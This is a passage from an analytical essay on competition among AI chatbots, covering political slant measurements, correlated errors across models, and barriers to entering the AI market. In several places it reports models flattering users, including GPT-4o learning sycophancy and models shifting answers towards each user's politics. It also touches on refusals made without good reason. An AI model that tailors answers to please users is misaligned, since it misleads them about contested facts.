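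They also assumed that all users have the same interests. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. If providers can tailor their systems to each user, then under a similar condition each user still does about as well as she would with an ideal system that had only the information all the providers share. If each provider must offer one system to everyone, there are equilibria in which people learn almost nothing. A provider might withhold a fact that would help most users to stop a few from acting on it in a way the provider dislikes. Open-weight models fall into this riskier category because anyone can download the same one. A stricter condition, with some further assumptions, restores the guarantee, but it fitted survey data less well.

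Personalisation can also lead a chatbot to flatter its users. When Törnberg and colleagues trained three models on feedback that identified each user's party, one model learned to give Democrats and Republicans different answers to roughly a fifth of new questions. Alice would notice if a tailored system misled her and would switch to another, but many real users might be pleased with it.

### The press and the ministry of truth

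Yann LeCun, who compared varied AI assistants to a varied press, predicts in the talk transcribed as *On the importance of Open Source AI* that people will soon get nearly all their information through AI assistants. He argues that all such systems are biased, so relying on a handful of American and Chinese companies to provide them would endanger democracy and cultural diversity.

LeCun's remedy is an open foundation model that anyone can adapt. In Tapestry, a project he helped start, participants would train a shared model on their own computers and exchange only its parameters, so each would keep control of its data. He thinks this joint effort could overtake the closed systems, and that it would have to, because people "will just use the best system that's around".

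This would probably most help people whose languages and histories the leading models handle badly. But the assistants would be built on a common base, so even those with different politics could share its gaps and mistakes. Variety could also be greater between countries than within them. If a government supplies the only good assistant in the national language, it adds to the range of viewpoints worldwide, but people who speak that language may still hear only the government's.

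In *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, the legal scholar Jiawei Zhang (2024) describes an internal market in which chatbots compete with each other and an external one in which they compete with other sources of information. He argues that enough competition in both can reduce bias, misinformation and harmful content, which would make licences and mandatory bans on content unnecessary. He doesn't expect it to solve privacy or copyright problems. He cites the fairness doctrine as a case in which regulators exaggerated the danger of a new technology and later dropped their rules as other outlets multiplied.

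Zhang expects companies to improve their chatbots as long as competition is possible and critical users can recognise when the answers get worse. People notice when an answer is slow or irrelevant, but political slant is harder to recognise because a one-sided answer can read just as well as a fair one. This strengthens the case for the transparency rules and audits he supports, since outsiders could then find slant that users miss.

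In *When it Comes to AI, the Market for Truth Outperforms the Ministry*, Mattox and Krosse, who both work for the American philanthropic organisation Stand Together or its affiliated trust, compare competition and official control. Their main example is the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. When asked whether Russia had invaded Ukraine, DeepSeek replied that a direct yes or no might not fit the official narrative. They also cite a six-country study by The Future of Free Speech, a research centre at Vanderbilt University, which ranked the United States first and China last for their approach to regulating AI.

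This is a strong argument against letting a government dictate answers, but it doesn't show that uncensored companies give good ones. Mattox and Krosse partly recognise this and want regular public rankings of AI models to push developers to improve. They report that after FIRE began ranking universities on free speech, the top score rose from 64 percent in 2020 to nearly 80 percent in 2026. Rankings can evidently get institutions to pay attention, but we can't tell from the top score alone how the other universities did. And a ranking that rewards chatbots for refusing fewer questions won't necessarily make their answers more accurate.

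### Several views inside one system

A developer can also put the variety into a single system. Zhang (2024), in *ChatGPT as the Marketplace of Ideas*, calls ChatGPT the closest anyone has come to building Holmes's market. In his comparison, the training data are the marketplace, and statements compete by how often they appear, since a model learns which words are likely to follow others. A popular falsehood can therefore prevail over a rare truth, which is also a long-standing criticism of the marketplace of ideas. An important difference is that Holmes imagined people deciding which ideas to accept, whereas frequency in the data partly reflects who publishes the most.

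Zhang thinks nobody can reach the truth on contested ideas, so he doesn't want developers or regulators to make it the goal. He would train chatbots to present competing views with the reasons for each, and he would tolerate some false statements if they came with good enough reasons. Fisher and colleagues call a similar technique "reasonable pluralism". When they asked ten models political opinion questions, GPT-4o presented several views in 99 percent of its answers and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 69 percent. GPT-4o also classified the answers, and a human check of a small sample found only 75 percent agreement. In Schaul's later test, a newer model behind ChatGPT mostly argued one side, which suggests that the results may not carry over to other models or questions.

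In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether partisans dislike neutral answers. They defined a neutral answer as one that both sides approve of as much and as equally as possible. Suppose supporters and opponents of stricter gun laws approve of four answers at these rates, respectively: 85% and 40%, 45% and 80%, 70% and 68%, and 30% and 30%. The last answer, which might be a refusal, treats the sides equally, but both sides approve of the third answer more, so the definition rules out the last. Of the other three, the third has the smallest gap in approval and counts as the neutral answer.

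Stray and colleagues asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers on 20 divisive issues without knowing which model had written them. The "balanced" answers gave each side one short paragraph and ended with a sentence about trade-offs. On average, the two sides' approval of these answers differed by less than 5 percent. Approval was less than 10 percent lower for balanced answers than for answers that argued for the rater's own side.

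That is encouraging for anyone who fears that a balanced chatbot would lose its users, although rating four answers in a survey is very different from choosing a chatbot to use every day. Both sides could also approve of a wrong answer, which is one reason to limit the method to disputes about values, as Stray and colleagues did. They prefer one AI source that everyone trusts to conflicting sources that are each trusted by a different hostile group, but they allow for AI built for advocacy.

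Putting all the views in one system has drawbacks that competing systems avoid. Someone has to decide which views are reasonable, and people whose views are left out have no alternative. Any mistake, or any change the owner makes, reaches everyone. Fisher and colleagues add that answers covering every view tend to be long and can give weak claims the same standing as strong ones. Stray and colleagues cite Mill's wish that people meet opposing arguments in their most persuasive form, but Mill also wanted people to hear those arguments from someone who believed them, which a model that writes a paragraph for each side can't offer.

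A trusted summary could also affect the sources it relies on. *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization* (2026) presents an economic model in which publishers compete with an AI that synthesises information. While the AI is unreliable, they publish as before. As it improves, they put less emphasis on information that is valuable to everyone, and content polarises even though no publisher changes its political position. The effect is stronger when there are few publishers. They may hold back broadly useful information partly because it would improve the AI they compete with. The result is theoretical, and it would apply to several good AI systems as well as to one.

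A market of one-sided systems has the opposite weakness. People can turn to a rival system, but only those who do so hear the other side. If several independent companies each offered a chatbot that set out the main views, people who never compared chatbots would still hear more than one side, and no single owner could change every answer. Such a market would fail the variance test, because all the systems would give roughly the same balanced answer. That failure would matter if they all left out the same view, because users would have no rival system that included it.

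## How much AI systems differ in viewpoint and error

The lopsided and even markets used to test the variance formula were hypothetical. To tell which kind real chatbots resemble, researchers need to score each system's slant, and the score can depend heavily on the method. They also need to check whether the systems make the same mistakes, because two chatbots could recommend opposite candidates and still give the same wrong election date.

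### Measuring slant

The simplest way to measure a model's political views is to give it a questionnaire. The Political Compass asks whether people agree with a series of statements, then places them on an economic scale from left to right and a social one from authoritarian to libertarian. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, cites research in which 25 of 26 models landed in the left-libertarian quarter. Timoneda also cites research in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums. Few people ask a chatbot to fill in a questionnaire, so its answers may reveal little about the explanations and essays people do ask for.

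The paired-prompt method comes closer to ordinary use. The tester asks for the same piece of work from opposite sides, such as one essay defending the Democrats' health policy and another defending the Republicans', and compares the results. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. A pair counted as even-handed if both answers were similarly detailed, engaged and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 96 percent, two Claude models 95 and 94 percent, GPT-5 89 percent and Meta's Llama 4 66 percent. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95 and 96 percent for two newer Claude models.

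These scores measure how well a model argues for either side when asked. A model could write two equally good essays and still favour one side when a user asks an open question. Anthropic also used one of its own models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the grader. GPT-5 agreed with its judgments of even-handedness 92 percent of the time, and the two differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers in which one sounded helpful and neutral but hadn't done what the prompt asked.

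OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tested the company's own models on about 500 questions covering 100 topics, with five versions for each topic, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o scored 0.107. The newer GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions produced more biased answers than charged conservative ones did.

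OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes recipes and computer code, so the figure is a poor measure of bias in answers to political questions. The test also excluded web search, which chatbots now rely on for much of their election coverage.

According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had more than 10,000 Americans rate answers to 30 political questions from 24 models made by eight companies. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) adds that the raters didn't know which model had written each answer, and that Democrats and Republicans agreed about the direction of the slant. The raters judged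 Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. Telling a model to be neutral made its answers seem noticeably less left-leaning, particularly to Republicans.

Agreement between Democrats and Republicans is good evidence of slant, because Democrats had little reason to exaggerate it. But readers who notice a loaded phrase may still miss an omitted fact, and they may mistake an accurate answer for a biased one because it makes their party look bad.

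In 2025 there were many brands, but American readers saw nearly all of them as leaning the same way. Fisher and colleagues had described the market of early 2025 similarly. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) note in a report on AI and free expression that the raters saw even Grok 3 as strongly left-leaning.

### Grok moves away from the others

By 2026 Grok had changed. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) tested six models before Sweden's election that September. They gave each model 77 writing tasks, such as speeches and opinion pieces, on each of 107 policy proposals. They worded each request three ways (neutral, for and against the proposal) and collected about 148,000 texts in Swedish. Another AI model classified the texts, and the researchers scored them from −2 (entirely against the proposal) to +2 (entirely for it).

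When the request was neutral, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral took similar positions, while GPT wrote balanced text on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok differed most on migration, crime and gender. On requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, it averaged +1.2, while the other five averaged about 0. On introducing a third legal gender, Grok averaged −0.5 and the others +0.8. Even so, all six models were closest overall to the Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party, though Grok was almost as close to the conservative Moderates. The differences were too small to show that any model favoured a party.

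Some of the similarity may come from a shared tendency to argue for whatever the request mentions. No model wrote mostly against any of the 107 neutrally worded proposals. On average, the five models other than Grok supported both a third legal gender and the repeal of Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, which are politically opposed proposals. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) warns more generally that the way researchers construct prompts can distort measurements of a model's political stance.

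The gap was much wider in a test that did not allow hedging. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) describes how Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, told two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 American midterm races. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92 percent of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97 percent. They agreed in fewer than one race in ten. A district's partisan lean seemed to make little difference. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

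Most voters wouldn't get these answers. Convovo used the developer interface, and the ordinary apps declined to choose, according to Sizov's *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (2026). Parikh later got similar recommendations from the apps with simple prompts, and suspects that the same leanings affect answers to less direct questions, such as which issues matter most. Grok's web searches turned up a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 percent of its answers. Without web access, it refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026). What a model searches for may therefore matter as much as what it learned in training.

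A system's average position may also not show how its answers vary between users. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations in which scripted users revealed a randomly assigned political view through small talk, then asked about a disputed subject. On abortion, GPT-5.5 answered every user and shifted towards that user's view. Google's open-weight Gemma took no position with any user. Claude took a position with 35 percent of strongly conservative users and almost no one else, but it didn't adopt those users' view. Grok 4.3 agreed with conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers.

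A system that agrees with everyone can have the same average position as one that gives everyone the same moderate answer. Grok 3 accommodated both liberals and conservatives on abortion. Grok 4.3 stopped accommodating liberals, but its average position barely changed.

Grok also writes an online encyclopedia, Grokipedia. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compares its biographies of 1,022 American politicians with Wikipedia's. On average, the Republicans' biographies were further to the right in Grokipedia, while the Democrats' were in the same position in both. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) notes that some evaluations of Grok itself place it with the left-leaning majority of models, while others find it to be the only right-leaning one. Differences in the releases tested and the questions asked probably explain part of this disagreement.

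### The same wrong answers

Shared mistakes are easier to study on exam questions than in politics, because exam questions have right answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, this happened 60 percent of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so models picking among them at random would have matched a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, models matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

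Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, had more mistakes in common. The more accurate two models were, the more their remaining mistakes matched, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Current models would get many more of these questions right than the older ones tested, but the pattern gives little reason to expect that better models will make more varied mistakes.

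If someone checks one chatbot's answer against another's and both are wrong, the two will give the same wrong answer six times in ten, at the rate on the first leaderboard. The other four times, the answers will differ, so the user can at least tell that something is wrong.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and compared a sample of the ratings with human ones. The models' errors, measured against the human ratings, had a correlation of about 0.65, where 0 means that errors are unrelated and 1 that they rise and fall together perfectly. They then simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3 percent if the employers' choices had been independent. Chatbots could likewise all pass over an unusual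 political argument if they undervalue it for the same reasons.

Correlated errors are also a problem for the bias tests by Anthropic, OpenAI and the Swedish researchers, which all relied on AI graders. Kim and colleagues found that AI graders overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a grader accepts mistakes it would have made. When Claude and GPT-5 agree that an answer is even-handed, they may be right or may both have missed the same bias. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed less often, 85 percent of the time, and some of their extra disagreement could be useful.

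### Rivers of time

Many questions have no single right answer, so different models could in principle answer them differently. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests, chosen from a collection of 26,000 based on real conversations. They reported 25 of the models in detail, collecting 50 responses per request from each. They compared the responses using software that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar content. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 71 to 82 percent.

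Some of the overlap was word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of phone cases. Most models compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that two answers to the same request will look alike because they share a subject and a format. They collected pairs of answers that expressed different ideas and found that 20 to 32 percent of the pairs still had a similarity above 80 percent. The original study's pairs exceeded that threshold two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but much less than in the raw figures. In a new test with 15 models, although 80.5 percent of the metaphors about time mentioned a river, the others used a wider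 range of images than just a weaver. Time was also one of the least diverse of the 12 subjects tested.

Neither team collected human answers for comparison. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett that did, and it found that models' responses to creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's did. The evidence therefore supports the view that models strongly tend towards the most obvious answer, though "hivemind" overstates it. If political arguments follow the same pattern, most chatbots asked about the minimum wage would lead with the same two or three points and only occasionally mention rarer ones.

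### Why rivals converge

Jiang and colleagues can't say exactly why the models are so alike, because the companies keep their training methods secret. Shared web text is an obvious possible cause. Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro, in their chapter of the report by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, think the large commercial models' training data is unlikely to differ much.

Later training can push models in the same direction. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* reports that earlier models refined with human feedback moved towards the views of more liberal, better educated and richer people. If companies hire similar people to rate answers and give them similar guidelines, their models will probably shift in similar ways.

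Models also learn from each other. AI-written text is now common on the web, where developers may collect it to train new models, and some developers deliberately train a model on a stronger one's outputs. A model trained on another model's text can pick up that model's mistakes as well as its skills.

AI companies are trying to make their systems sound alike, at least on politics. Anthropic has trained Claude to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal, and OpenAI writes that ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction. Fortune (2025) reports that the whole industry is under pressure from the Trump administration's procurement rules and from complaints of bias that can become business risks. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* interprets some of Claude's training, such as the instruction to respect traditional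 values, as an adjustment to current American political demands. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that researchers in Sweden thought most companies were aiming for neutral and inoffensive text, with Grok as the exception.

This kind of sameness is much less worrying than shared mistakes, unless all the balanced answers leave out the same view.

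### What five models are worth

The cost of correlated errors follows from a short calculation. Suppose n sources each estimate the same quantity. Their errors all have variance σ², and any two of them have correlation r on average. The error of their average then has variance

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The average of m independent sources would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent sources that the group is worth:

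m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Five models with r = 0.6 are worth 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5 independent sources. Adding more models of the same kind barely helps, because m can never exceed 1/r:

| Correlation of errors | 2 models | 5 models | 20 models | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 | unlimited |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
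| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

At the résumé test's correlation of 0.65, 20 models are equivalent to about 1.5 independent raters. The leaderboard's 60 percent can't be used in the formula because it is a rate of agreement rather than a correlation, and random guessers would agree 33 percent of the time.

The Swedish results allow a rougher calculation. The average correlation between the six models' positions, across all pairs, was about 0.77, which makes them equivalent to 1.2 independent sources. Without Grok, the correlation rises to about 0.85, and the other five are equivalent to 1.1. These are correlations between positions on issues such as taxes and school reform, not between errors, so the figures measure how varied the positions were rather than how much accuracy a reader would gain.

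The formula also gives some support to the marketplace argument. Sources whose errors point in opposite directions are worth more than independent ones. With r = −0.5, two such sources are worth four independent ones. This is the best case for having both Grok and GPT. It applies to estimates, such as how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate, where opposite errors can cancel. It doesn't apply to Convovo's question, because a choice between a Republican and a Democrat can't be averaged.

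The formula does not account for a constant lean. If every model places every policy 0.3 points too far to the left, their average will also be 0.3 points too far left, even if the rest of their errors are independent.

### When agreement is no problem

Models may agree because they are right. Timoneda found that five of the six systems kept their positions on climate change and Nazism whatever the user believed, and more variety on those topics would have meant worse answers. Kim and colleagues avoid treating correct agreement as a problem by counting only shared mistakes, but a reader may still do better with accurate models that make the same mistakes than with weaker models that make different ones.

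If two independent models each answer 70 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, they are both right 49 percent of the time, both wrong 9 percent of the time, and disagree on the other 42 percent. Two identical models that are right 90 percent of the time are both wrong only slightly more often, on 10 percent of questions, and both right on the rest. Most people would sensibly choose the identical pair, but without disagreement to warn them, they would have no way to tell which tenth of the answers to doubt.

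Counting brands may also understate the variety available, because one model can produce text from many viewpoints. All six models tested by Bruinsma and colleagues complied at least 97 percent of the time on average when asked for text against a proposal, and compliance ranged from 83 to 93 percent when they were asked for text in favour. Schaeffer and colleagues got more varied metaphors by changing the prompt. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes settings that let users change how ChatGPT presents information, and developers can go further by retraining an open-weight model.

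Models don't always argue the side a user requests. In Greene and Shapiro's 2025 test of 19 issues, GPT and DeepSeek never refused a request, but when asked for a social media post answering "no" to a political question, each wrote one answering "yes" 22 percent of the time. GPT tended to avoid arguing against free speech, for example. Users also have to think to ask for the other side, and most of what they read will be the model's default output.

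Instructions change a model's arguments more easily than its knowledge. If a model has a statistic wrong, it may repeat the error in both a conservative essay and a liberal one. OpenAI presents a related point as an advantage of ChatGPT's settings, saying that they change how ChatGPT communicates the facts but not the facts themselves.

Grok's shift shows that a company can give its system a different viewpoint when its owner wants one. In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall considers whether this could lead to healthy competition between informed political views or to media controlled by billionaires. Grok's choice of candidates and its Swedish essays are evidence about its politics. But a reader who consults Grok, Claude and GPT most needs to know whether Grok would catch a mistake that the other two both make, and this evidence doesn't show that.

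## Barriers to entry for AI developers

Elon Musk could give Grok a different viewpoint because he owns a company that trains its own models, which most people with an unusual outlook do not. An association of small farmers, for example, might think the leading chatbots neglect the countryside and want to offer one that gives it serious attention. The association would need computing power, data, engineers, a supply of current news and a way to reach users, and its chatbot would have to meet any safety rules that applied. Even if existing companies compete fiercely, the market is open to new entrants only if groups like this can afford all of that.

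### Leading and following

OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites estimates that the largest training runs would soon cost $1 billion. Some legal scholars infer from such figures that AI may be a natural monopoly, meaning a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two. Railways are the usual example, because a second line between the same two towns is mostly waste. AI seems similar because training a model is expensive, while answering one more question costs very little.

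Goldstein and Salib reply that the fixed cost of training would have to be large compared with the market to keep out competitors, and that it isn't. In their rough figures, a company might spend $1 billion on training and $5 billion on running a model that brings in more than $10 billion. If two companies each trained a model and split the same customers, they would together spend $7 billion instead of $6 billion, a modest extra cost for a second supplier. These figures may make the argument look slightly stronger than it is, since companies keep having to train new models. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the leading companies lose money, which they attribute mainly to spending on research and growth.

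Their main argument is that matching an existing model costs much less than being the first to reach its level of ability. They cite research finding that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability halves about every eight months. Ability also rises slowly with computing power. A 2020 study of this relationship, known as a "scaling law", found that a model's prediction error falls roughly in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is the computing power used in training. A developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would therefore have only about 12 percent more error, although small differences in this error can matter a good deal in use.

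How cheap following is depends on how far behind a developer is willing to be. Goldstein and Salib also cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of the largest training runs doubles every eight months. Suppose both trends hold and the leader now spends F. The leading model of L months ago cost F × 2^(−L/8) at the time, and the cost of matching it has since fallen by the same factor again. A follower therefore pays F × 2^(−L/4). If F is $1 billion:

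| Months behind the leader | Cost of the follower's training run |
|---|---|
| 6 | $354 million |
| 12 | $125 million |
| 24 | $16 million |

On these trends, a developer six months behind the leader still pays about a third as much, and the cost of staying a year behind doubles every eight months.

The Chinese company DeepSeek beat these trends. In late 2024, it reported training its V3 model, which easily outperformed GPT-4, for just over $5 million. Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, objects that this figure leaves out most of the research and equipment, and cites an estimate of about $500 million for the whole effort. Goldstein and Salib answer that DeepSeek has now done the research, so anyone can reproduce a model of that standard for around $5 million. They can both be right, because the larger sum covers building a company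 that can develop near-frontier models independently, while the smaller covers a single training run using known methods. A large farmers' association might raise $5 million, but by December 2026 the resulting model would be two years out of date.

### Starting from someone else's model

The farmers would do better to download a model. According to The Next Web, the French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters, in late October 2026. Amazon followed on December 1 with Ergo, which it presented as an American alternative to Chinese models. The Rundown AI reported that Ergo passed 65 percent of the tasks in Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 percent. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro did better than Ergo on two coding tests.

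Renting a model has become cheaper too. OpenAI initially charged $10 per million input tokens for o3 (a token is a chunk of text, often a short word). It launched the more capable GPT-5 in August 2025 at $1.25. In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis scored Meta's Muse Ember at 36 on its index of ability and Meta's Muse Wonder at 44. Ember cost about a fiftieth as much per task as Wonder.

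Goldstein and Salib's prediction that followers would quickly make leading abilities cheap has held up well so far. But the farmers' low cost of entry depends on very large companies continuing to share their models. Amazon, Alibaba and Mistral can each decide to withhold their next model, which would leave the farmers with one that slowly falls behind.

A developer can also learn from a leading model without having its weights. In distillation, the developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains a weaker one on the answers. Distillation is common and not itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competitors. The Next Web reported that in September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Reuters reported in November that Chinese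 officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. One American official told Reuters that the US government considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The disagreement affects how long it will stay cheap to follow the leading developers. If followers keep up through falling costs and their own discoveries, the leaders can't do much to stop them. If followers depend on copying, the leaders can restrict access to their models and governments can punish the copiers, which will make following more expensive.

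Cheap entry may increase the number of developers more than the number of viewpoints. If a group of farmers retrains one of Alibaba's models, they can change its tone and its opinions on farm subsidies fairly easily, but they can't easily restore facts that Alibaba left out. Models built on the same design also tend to share mistakes, and distillation can pass mistakes from one model to another. Ten adapted versions of one model could give opposing opinions on subsidies and all give the same wrong figure for farm incomes.

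Grounding gives the farmers a fairly cheap way to add something new. They could connect the model to crop reports, rural newspaper archives and the minutes of county meetings, and have it search them before it answers. Their chatbot would then have information its rivals lacked, whatever model it was built on.

### Money, engineers and data

A developer that wants to train a leading model needs more capital than most venture investors will risk. Barnett argues that large technology companies provide this capital through partnerships, and that competition authorities have been too quick to suspect them. His main example is Microsoft, which has committed about $13 billion to OpenAI since 2019 and supplied the data centres it needed.

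Authorities worried that Microsoft would control OpenAI or use its models to shut out other developers. Barnett finds little support for this in the terms of the deal. Microsoft has a minority stake without voting rights. In January 2025 it stopped being OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing power and kept only a right of first refusal, which it gave up that October. OpenAI has licensed its technology to Apple, bought computing from Google and undercut Microsoft's prices for AI software. Barnett adds that Microsoft's money may have let OpenAI overtake Google, which invented the design behind today's language models. He argues that critics of these deals should have to show how an independent company could otherwise have entered the market as quickly.

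Barnett makes a strong case that Microsoft helped to create a competitor to Google, but his evidence is less reassuring about who gets to enter the market. By his count, Google's parent company, Alphabet, invested in 136 AI firms between July 2019 and December 2025, but only two developed foundation models. One of the two was Anthropic, which Amazon also backs, so a leading independent developer depends partly on money from companies that sell competing models. Investors like these want a return, so a chatbot for small farmers would probably not interest them.

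Engineers are also scarce. In 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and senior staff of Inflection AI, which made its own model and chatbot, and Google did the same with the chatbot company Character.AI. Barnett cites press estimates of more than $1 billion for the first deal and $2.5 billion for the second, including licences to the companies' technology. He sees the deals as a response to the cost of developing models, but each also moved an independent team into one of the largest companies in the market. The farmers could manage with fewer and less prominent engineers because they would only be adapting a model.

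Goldstein and Salib think a change in training methods has largely removed one barrier to entry, the advantage that popular AI products get from user data. The legal scholar Tejas Narechania had argued that a popular product would collect more data from its users, improve faster and so attract still more users. Developers now improve models mainly by having them attempt hard problems and reinforcing the reasoning that led to correct answers. Users' messages add little, and OpenAI found in 2025 that relying too much on users' approval had taught GPT-4o to flatter them.

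This argument is convincing for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Arguments about political questions such as farm subsidies can't be checked that way, so real conversations may still help a developer train an AI system to discuss politics well, and OpenAI has far more of them through ChatGPT than a newcomer would.

Developers also pay for some data. OpenAI has paid for articles from publishers including News Corp, Axel Springer and the *Financial Times*. Barnett wants stronger enforcement of copyright so that developers pay for more of what they use. That would help support the people who write the articles, but unless licences were cheap, it would make entry harder for developers with less money than OpenAI.

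### Why rivals depend on Google

In *AI, Antitrust, and the Marketplace of Ideas* (April 2026), the legal scholar Maurice Stucke argues that chatbots' dependence on search gives Google an advantage that cheaper models won't remove. A model's training data ends at some date, and retraining is slow and expensive. To answer a question about a recent event, such as last night's vote in Congress, a chatbot turns the question into search queries and treats the results as fact. Its answer can therefore be only about as good as the search engine behind it.

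Search engines improve with use, because they record which results people click on. Google handles roughly 90 percent of general searches outside China. On phones, it receives nineteen times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined. Microsoft would need 17.5 years to collect the query and click data that Google collects in 13 months. Of 3.7 million different phrases that people typed into Google or Microsoft's Bing during one week, 93 percent appeared only on Google and 4.8 percent only on Bing. Google's advantage is therefore greatest for unusual questions and fresh news.

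An AI company that competes with Google can pay Google for search results, rely on a weaker engine or build its own. Google estimated in 2020 that reproducing its search infrastructure would cost Apple about $20 billion. A company that pays Google for results becomes the customer of a competitor, since Google also sells Gemini. Stucke warns that Google could give Gemini better results, give rivals worse ones, charge them more or refuse to supply them at all. Google already grounds Gemini with a fast internal search system that it doesn't offer directly to outsiders, and it turned down OpenAI's request for a partnership.

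Chatbots from several companies have become better at finding news since October 2025, when Stucke found that ChatGPT and Claude had no information about Charlie Kirk's death. OpenAI built its own search index after having trouble with the quality of outside suppliers. Brave, a small company, sells search results to AI developers.

In a July decision, the European Commission, which enforces competition law in the European Union, found that Google's chatbots still search the web better than ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's assistant. It attributed this to Google's search data, according to PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (2026). The article also mentions an unnamed company that is building a search engine to handle about 80 percent of its traffic itself. A rich enough rival can perhaps stop depending on Google this way, but the farmers would have to rent access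 to someone else's search engine.

Shared search can also make chatbots more alike. Google typically passes only the first ten results to a model. If several chatbots use Google, none of them will receive a farming newspaper that appears on the second page of results, even if their developers have very different politics.

### The search case

In August 2024 a federal judge in Washington, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, partly by paying billions of dollars to make its search engine the default in browsers and on phones. Mehta chose cautious remedies in 2025, partly because he thought AI might soon challenge Google without the court's help. He wrote that AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than any search company had been in decades, except perhaps Microsoft.

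Mehta ordered Google to give qualified competitors some of the data in its search index, but only once. He refused to require regular updates or to forbid Google from favouring its own products. He also refused to let publishers withhold their articles from Google's AI while staying in its search results, noting that no publisher had testified. Stucke calls the reasoning "baffling", because AI companies can hardly end Google's dominance in search while they need search results to answer questions. OpenAI has its own index, which gives Mehta's view some support. But a single copy of Google's index is of little use for news, because it starts to go out of date immediately.

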